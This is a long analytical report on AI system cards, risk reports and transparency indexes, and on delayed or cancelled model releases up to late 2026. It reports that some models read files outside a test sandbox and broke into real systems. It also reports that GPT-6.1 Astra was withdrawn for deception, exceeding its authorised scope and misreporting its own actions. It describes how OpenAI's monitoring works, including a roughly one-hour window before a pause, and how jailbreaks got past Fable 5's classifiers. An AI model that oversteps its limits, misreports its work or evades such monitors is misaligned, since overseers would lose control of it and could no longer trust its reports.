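OpenAI published *Update to GPT-5 System Card* on the day it released the GPT-5.2 family. The card describes the safety measures as largely the same as for earlier models. The disagreement is therefore about whether one card can cover versions with clearly different abilities. A lab that bases its safeguards on measured capability should publish measurements of its most capable version, even though skill at reading figures doesn't make a model dangerous. The post makes the same complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained either omission publicly.

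Whether a card is late can also depend on what counts as a release. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Google published its account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. A delay like this matters less when few people have access, provided they get the safety results.

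### What a lab leaves out

Even a system card published on time is a developer's account of its own product. The developer chooses the tests, the model version and the examples, and some of the evidence is secret. For instance, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for automating AI research, and says in support that AI has not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. But it redacted many of the underlying indicators from its public risk report. METR also used a source of information that it could not disclose.

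As an unusual check on this selection, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft of the card's alignment section and asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. The model could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment.

Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. It objected to omissions, including the thin coverage of rare behaviours in the audit. It pointed to an incident in which Fable 5.1 had read files outside the isolated environment where an outside partner was testing it. The card describes this incident, but it covers only in aggregate two other worrying observations that staff had grouped with it internally. Mythos 5 also noted that the draft didn't mention a borderline audit result on a sensitive type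 of content.

Anthropic published the review and agreed with its broad conclusions. It had left out the borderline result because the result was within the range of random variation. The two other observations came from outside partners, and Anthropic said it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. That judgment may well be right, but readers can't check it, and without the review they wouldn't have known about the observations.

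The experiment can't replace an outside review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, Mythos 5, chose what it could read, and asked it for a summary that was fit for publication and revealed no commercially sensitive information. A model might also share its developer's idea of what matters. Still, Mythos 5 could compare the draft with what staff had told each other in private, which outside critics can't do.

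Those critics have to work from the published text. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the June 2026 card overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims and understated how serious some declines in safety were. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about training data contaminated with test material. Simula found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as common to the leading labs.

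### Corrections and changing tests

Labs revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the card's change log lists updates on three later dates.

- On 9 September OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also rewrote the section on how the model reasons about graders and removed a chart that it thought confusing.
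- On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with the wrong configuration. It also noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and added results for the new versions.
- On 29 September it added an appendix on Dots, its new agents based on Astra.

The log shows that OpenAI corrects mistakes and tells readers when it does. But the company added its most important qualification, about what a clean alignment test can prove, six days after launch, when many people had presumably already read the card. The log also omits the health scores that OpenAI replaced, so readers can't tell how large the error was.

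Anthropic has made similar corrections. A day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. It revised the Fable 5 card two days after release because it had replaced a safeguard on AI development work with one that passes such requests to an Opus model. The old safeguard appears to be the measure Simula had criticised, which reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

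Some errors persist across several system cards. Gray Swan ran tests for several Anthropic cards and later discovered that results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been using extended reasoning. Anthropic reported the error and gave corrected figures in the later card for Fable 5.1.

Scores also change because labs change their tests. Anthropic updated its image-based virology test for the September card. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and readers have reason to be equally wary of other small gaps between models. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it also changes its policies, graders and data.

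Comparing labs is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that labs often test different things, and that two labs reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings. They wrote just after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the same week.

### A study of 100 model cards

Mamirov and colleagues also looked beyond the leading labs. They checked 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for 11 kinds of information. For each kind, they recorded whether the card gave details, only mentioned it or left it out.

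More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and uses to avoid. Only interpretability, at around 20%, was below half, so the figures don't support a chart caption in the study which states that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%". The study has better evidence that many cards mentioned safety without going into detail. The cards were also hard to compare, since developers had used 97 different headings for information about usage alone.

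The study doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 100 cards or who graded them. Many developers on Hugging Face are small teams or individuals, so the results are weak evidence about the system cards of large labs.

Those labs do appear in a separate part of the study, in which software searched the web for information about 50 models and three language models voted on how complete it was, at a total cost of less than $3. Each model could receive up to 4 points for information about deceptive behaviour, a subject central to alignment. Public information about the 50 models earned 52 of the 200 possible points, or about a quarter.

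Mamirov and colleagues do not report that people checked these scores, and their search may have missed some of the information they counted as missing. They also describe their scheme as having 23 subsections, but the published table lists 36. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all scored about 80%, even though the same researchers had found large differences in depth between xAI's and Anthropic's cards. The score is therefore probably a much better measure of whether a card covers a subject than of how well it does so.

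### Reporting standards and independent audits

A common reporting standard could make cards easier to compare. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM in 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and includes a three-page template. For each test, a lab should explain which real threat the test relates to, how it built and scored the test, which version of the model it used and how it tried to get the model's best performance. The lab should also report how people did on the same test and how the result affected its conclusion.

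Anthropic's September card already meets much of what STREAM asks for. For the RNA task, it gives the number of attempts, the time limit, the human participants' scores and the name of the company that graded the work. It does less well on STREAM's request that labs explain what result would have changed their conclusion. Anthropic names scores that would show "notable capability" on its automated tests. Mythos 5.1 exceeded those scores on both tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because of what the experts had found. Anthropic doesn't specify what expert findings would have changed that decision.

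A reporting standard improves how a lab describes the tests it chooses to publish, but it can't reveal the tests the lab leaves out or show that the numbers are right. Independent audits are meant to do both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify labs' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was much narrower. METR examined one kind of capability and did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's policies.

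Audits would expose a lab's secrets to more people, and an auditor who depends on labs for income has a reason to be lenient. A thorough audit could also easily take longer than the gap between releases, which was less than six weeks for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Auditing a company's testing procedures once or twice a year, with shorter checks of each model, would be more realistic than a full audit before every release.

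An auditor would also need the right to publish. Anthropic knew about the two observations that its September card doesn't describe, but needed someone else's permission to discuss them. Labs and outside testers could avoid this by agreeing in advance on which findings either side may disclose.

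## Transparency notes and company-wide disclosure

A system card describes a model, but most organisations buy a finished service that combines one or more models with filters, search and the customer's own data. The customer decides what to use the service for and who checks its output, and both affect how safe it is. Microsoft writes its transparency notes for these customers.

### A document for the customer

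Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *Now available* (Summers, 2024) announced a transparency note for it in September 2024. In February 2026 Microsoft moved the contents into a new format, the application card, and retired the note. Microsoft still uses the older name for other documents, such as its transparency note for individual users of Copilot (2026), which includes advice for teenagers and the adults responsible for them.

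The card for Microsoft 365 Copilot lists intended uses, such as summarising meetings, searching company documents and drafting emails. It then explains how the service handles a request.

1. The user types a request in a program such as Word.
2. Copilot makes the request more specific and can add material from emails, files and other company data, but only data that this user already has permission to open. It sends the result to a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic.
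3. It runs the model's response through filters for harmful content and through security, compliance and privacy checks.
4. The response appears in the program, where the user can review it.

The second step matters to any company about to switch the service on. If the company has carelessly given all its staff access to the payroll folder, Copilot can use the salaries in an answer to any of them. The company should fix its permissions first, but it would not learn this from a system card for the underlying model.

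The card warns that Copilot may state things that are not in the documents it is summarising. It also advises against uses that could seriously injure someone or affect their access to work, credit or housing. Ranking job applicants is one such use. But another part of the card says that customers who do use AI for such decisions should make sure the people affected can understand the decision, appeal against it and correct their data. These customers also have to find out what the law requires and arrange for someone to check the output.

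A system card helps outsiders judge whether a developer should have released a model, while the application card helps customers decide what to do with the released product. The application card provides much less evidence. It names nine risks that Microsoft tested for, including prompt injection and violent content, and describes the methods, but it gives no scores, so customers can't tell from it how often Copilot invents a fact or whether it does so less than last year. For known weaknesses of Anthropic's models, the card refers readers to Anthropic's own system card.

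Microsoft's transparency note for Azure OpenAI, a service for developers who build products on OpenAI's models, leaves even more to the customer. It warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content and, when summarising, harmful content. It therefore advises customers to evaluate their filter settings before launch and monitor the product afterwards. It also recommends running a model that operates a computer in a virtual machine without access to sensitive data, because the model may take risky, unauthorised actions.

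This advice is specific and useful, but Microsoft doesn't say in its GPT-5.4 warning how much the risk has risen, so each developer has to measure it separately. Microsoft calls the arrangement shared responsibility. That is reasonable when only the customer knows how it will use the service, but less so for the GPT-5.4 comparison, which Microsoft presumably made before issuing the warning.

### Reports on a whole company

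Some risks come from how a lab operates, and a document about one model or product can easily miss them. Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed attempt to cover these risks. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second, at 186 pages, on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the company describes what its models can do, how they behave and what protections it has, and then estimates the remaining risk.

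The August report covers Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic has no plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Labs publish system cards when they release models, so a model that only the lab's staff use may never get one.

The report also disclosed mistakes that were not specific to one model. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the largest, which lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists others, including failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources and, in one run, directly training a model on misaligned behaviour. He had doubted that these reports would be worth much but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. But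 he thinks it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats the report analyses.

A company can report only the problems it knows about. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had not noticed the missing filters earlier, so its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons was too favourable and it had to revise it in August.

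Readers also can't see everything the company knows. Anthropic said it redacted parts of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 because some passages could have helped people misuse models and others would have revealed commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Its technical staff could read the full version, and it planned to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) had also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a better check than the company's own assurance.

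GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and if Anthropic also considers the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

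Such reviews can lead to disagreement. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had access to unpublished material and still found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reader with only the public version would have had much less information for judging the claim.

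In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and tries to estimate how much the models helped them. In a system card written before release, the company can only predict such cases. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives a convenient overview of what the company says it is doing to meet its voluntary commitments, but here too the company is describing its own conduct.

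Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* covers a larger and more varied business. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It gave more than 450 proposed uses a closer review because they could, for example, cause injury or affect someone's legal rights. Over 30% of these involved agents or similar systems. No product card would show the scale of this work or the growing share of agents in it. But a count of reviews doesn't show how often they stopped or changed a product, which would be better evidence that the process works.

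### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies choose what goes into all these documents, so it helps when outsiders compare them against a fixed list. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, does this for developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

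The list has 100 indicators. Each covers one piece of information, such as how much energy the company used to train its main model, and comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, including data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself and its distribution, use and effects. A company can score up to 100 points. The researchers ask the company for a report or compile one from public information, score the report, and then let the company clarify its practices or disclose more.

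| Edition | Companies | List of indicators | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original | Public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | Reports from 7 companies, research on 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, both new to the index, scored 32 and 26 even though they let anyone download their models' weights.

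The average fell from 58 to about 40, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also made several existing ones stricter. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The group of companies changed as well. Five of the 14 from 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers scored only 86 points combined. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly 8 points of the fall. Much of the earlier rise from 37 to 58 also came from a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators as the first edition, but companies could now submit information they had never published.

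Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Cases like these are better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the average.

The index also measures openness rather than safety. A company can gain points for reporting its energy use, and a high total doesn't mean its model is hard to misuse. The 2025 scores are now dated. They cover models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, and Anthropic published its first company-wide risk report two months after the scores came out. No new edition had appeared by early December 2026.

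### From disclosure to safer conduct

Supporters of disclosure expect it to make AI safer as well as better understood. It can make AI safer only if a lab publishes something important, someone reads and understands it and is able to act on it, and the lab or its customer then changes what it does. The evidence is strongest for the early steps.

Outside pressure can get labs to publish more. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the effect may not last. Stanford CRFM says 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Candour can also bring bad publicity, as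 Anthropic found when its missing filters made headlines.

Much less is known about whether customers read the documents. Liao, Subramonyam, Wang and a colleague (2023) interviewed 23 user experience designers, who often worked with models that others had trained. The researchers used a practical task to find out what the designers needed to know about a model, and concluded that designers lacked support in understanding its limitations. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency*, argue that no fixed set of questions can meet every reader's needs. That is a problem for any standard template, including Microsoft's.

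These studies examine what readers need, but no published study appears to have measured how many customers read a transparency note, or whether those who did used the service more safely. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) explains how documents could help customers and policymakers, which gives reason to expect benefits, but it doesn't measure them. Microsoft says it is still investigating who needs which information and when. It supported research at Berkeley that led to *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a playbook that advises managers but doesn't show whether anyone follows the advice. Microsoft could probably learn a good deal by checking how many Azure customers changed their filter settings after the GPT-5.4 warning.

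There is some indirect evidence that customers influence how transparent companies are. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places in the 2025 index, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Another possible reason is that these companies have fewer secrets worth protecting. Wan and colleagues, however, attribute the differences mostly to how much each company cares about transparency.

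Readers who understand a disclosure often have little power over the lab. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic but couldn't make the company change its conclusion. Members of the US Congress can ask questions and publicise the answers. Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The office pointed out that the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months.

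The same letter contains the clearest example of disclosure leading a lab to act. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its test transcripts, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. Mowshowitz also attributes the search to the events at OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it was still analysing what had happened.

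In this case the reader was a rival lab with the same kind of tests, its own transcripts to search and the authority to act on what it found. OpenAI had also described a specific failure, so other labs knew what to look for. An annual count of product reviews doesn't include that kind of detail.

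## Delayed, restricted and cancelled releases

A lab that knows a model poses a serious danger can hold it back as well as disclose the danger. Waiting gives the lab time to run more tests or build safeguards, though it doesn't make the model safer by itself. It can also give outsiders time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could break into. That time ends when a rival releases a comparable model. If a lab waits nine months but a rival releases one after five, outsiders have had only five months to prepare.

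Labs hold models back in several ways.

- In a staged release, the lab starts with a weaker version or a small group of users and expands from there.
- With vetted access, often called trusted access, only people and organisations that the lab has checked can use the model or its riskiest abilities. This can last indefinitely.
- In a training pause, the lab stops making a model more capable for a while.
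- In a cancellation, the lab gives up on releasing a particular version, though it may keep it for research.

Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can't limit a model to vetted users once they have published its weights. The best-documented cases of delayed, restricted and cancelled releases come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Restriction | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI withheld the full model from February 2019 | Fear of convincing fake news | Full release in November 2019 |
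| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limited it to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Release of Claude Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards, on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspended both on 12 June 2026 after a US government order | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Return of Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed its development and release on 7 August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Release on 3 September with limits on advanced cyber work |
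| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it on 28 September 2026 | Deception and acting beyond permission | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a weaker version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages from May and the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared and comparable models were available. Some researchers thought the delay wise and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

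Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia at the time, said that the staged release wasn't particularly useful, because others could easily reproduce the work, but that it might set a precedent. For the next seven years, labs mostly tested a model, added safeguards and then released it instead.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Its staff had been using the model for six weeks. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the search that uncovered it took 1,000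 runs and cost about $20,000 in computing.

The model was also far better than its predecessor at turning flaws into working attacks. In a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 1%. The test left out Firefox's other layers of defence, and the successful attacks tended to use the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed. The 72% figure therefore overstates the danger to Firefox users, but the difference between the two models is still very large.

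Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Meanwhile, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

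On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 handed risky questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The later Fable 5.1 did the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

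Smaller AI systems called classifiers control which requests Fable 5 may answer. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers is likely to get only these requests through, not dangerous ones. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, and internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

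Eighteen days is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones, but the work had started well before 22 May, so the dates don't prove that Anthropic rushed. However, the company both set the standard and decided when it had met it.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Both sides have confirmed these events. Anthropic published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesman defending the government's handling of them.

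Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, attackers lost little capability when Fable 5 was suspended. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

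On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

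This delay produced a safeguard, but only against a single technique that was apparently of little use to attackers. It also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending software. Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack and how easily others can discover them.

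Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, so that officials can test them before a broad release. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had to preview GPT-5.6 for the government before its wider release in July. The article questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and argues that if they do, companies need to know in advance what standards they must meet. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but says the law should set out a fair and transparent process for this.

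### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's longest public account of a delay concerns GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, and informed the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

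OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* linked the pause to Astra's possible rating. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the July incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face, so a security failure had at least as much to do with it as a test result. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer, until 28 August.

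The company used the time to isolate its training and testing systems from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. It admitted that the earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. The new monitoring system works in stages.

1. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.
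3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time for a model that can find and exploit flaws without help. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

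Further tests led OpenAI to confirm Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a version with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

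OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By then, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had added classifiers and monitoring to catch some of what got through. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

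OpenAI had not announced a release date before 7 August, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 27 days were really a delay. Not all the testers benefited from the extra time, since Apollo Research had only three days for its tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had doubted that the pause would hold up under commercial pressure. OpenAI did finish the security work it considered necessary before restarting the large run, but it alone decided what was necessary.

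Anthropic didn't follow with a pause of its own. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. This claim was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, less than three weeks earlier, that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

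OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other testing how it reported its own actions.

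Those faults may be connected to the autonomy that would have made the model attractive. People expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A model that seldom asks for permission gets more done alone, but it also has more opportunities to do something the user would have forbidden.

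GPT-6.1 is the best evidence so far that poor results on alignment tests can stop a commercial release. OpenAI had planned to launch it the following month, and the problem was the model's own behavior rather than the risk of misuse by attackers. The decision was probably easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models that same month, so it still had new products to sell. Without a release, OpenAI may not publish a system card, and outsiders may never learn how far GPT-6.1 fell short.

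News organisations disagreed about whether this was a cancellation. The Associated Press called it a delay in the headline of *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the *Journal*'s report, says OpenAI would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research.

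GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, with mixed results on alignment. OpenAI withheld one bad version from customers, but that doesn't show it has solved the underlying problem.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing is the most direct measure of what a delay achieved, because its purpose was to get flaws repaired. In an update of 22 May, titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave no total for how many of these the partners had fixed, but some clearly fixed many. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

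Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so more fixes were on the way. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

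The backlog remained after the 90 days. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws nearly five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. At that rate of about 40 fixes a month, clearing the reported flaws alone would take more than four years. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and at that faster rate the same work would still take about two years. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two totals.

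He also found that Claude had overrated the severity of the flaws. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because his employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic's figures also show overrating. When security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical, about 91% were real but only 62% were that severe.

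Another result from Anthropic's update suggests that access to the strongest model was not the main obstacle to fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general release, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these companies being able to repair their software directly, without waiting for volunteers. A delay aimed at helping defenders may therefore achieve more if the lab also pays for people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic donated $4 million, compared with the $100 million it offered in credits for finding more flaws.

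### Safeguards and the arrival of rivals

Delaying releases did more to improve the labs' own safeguards. Fable 5 had a set of classifiers that Anthropic had not been ready to rely on in April, and Astra came with monitoring that OpenAI had greatly expanded over the summer. Some of these protections had side effects. When Gray Swan tested the later Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, the fallback to Opus 4.8 was the weak point.

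Rivals caught up faster than Anthropic had expected. In April, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, predicted that other companies would release models as powerful as Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. OpenAI released Astra just under five months later. OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

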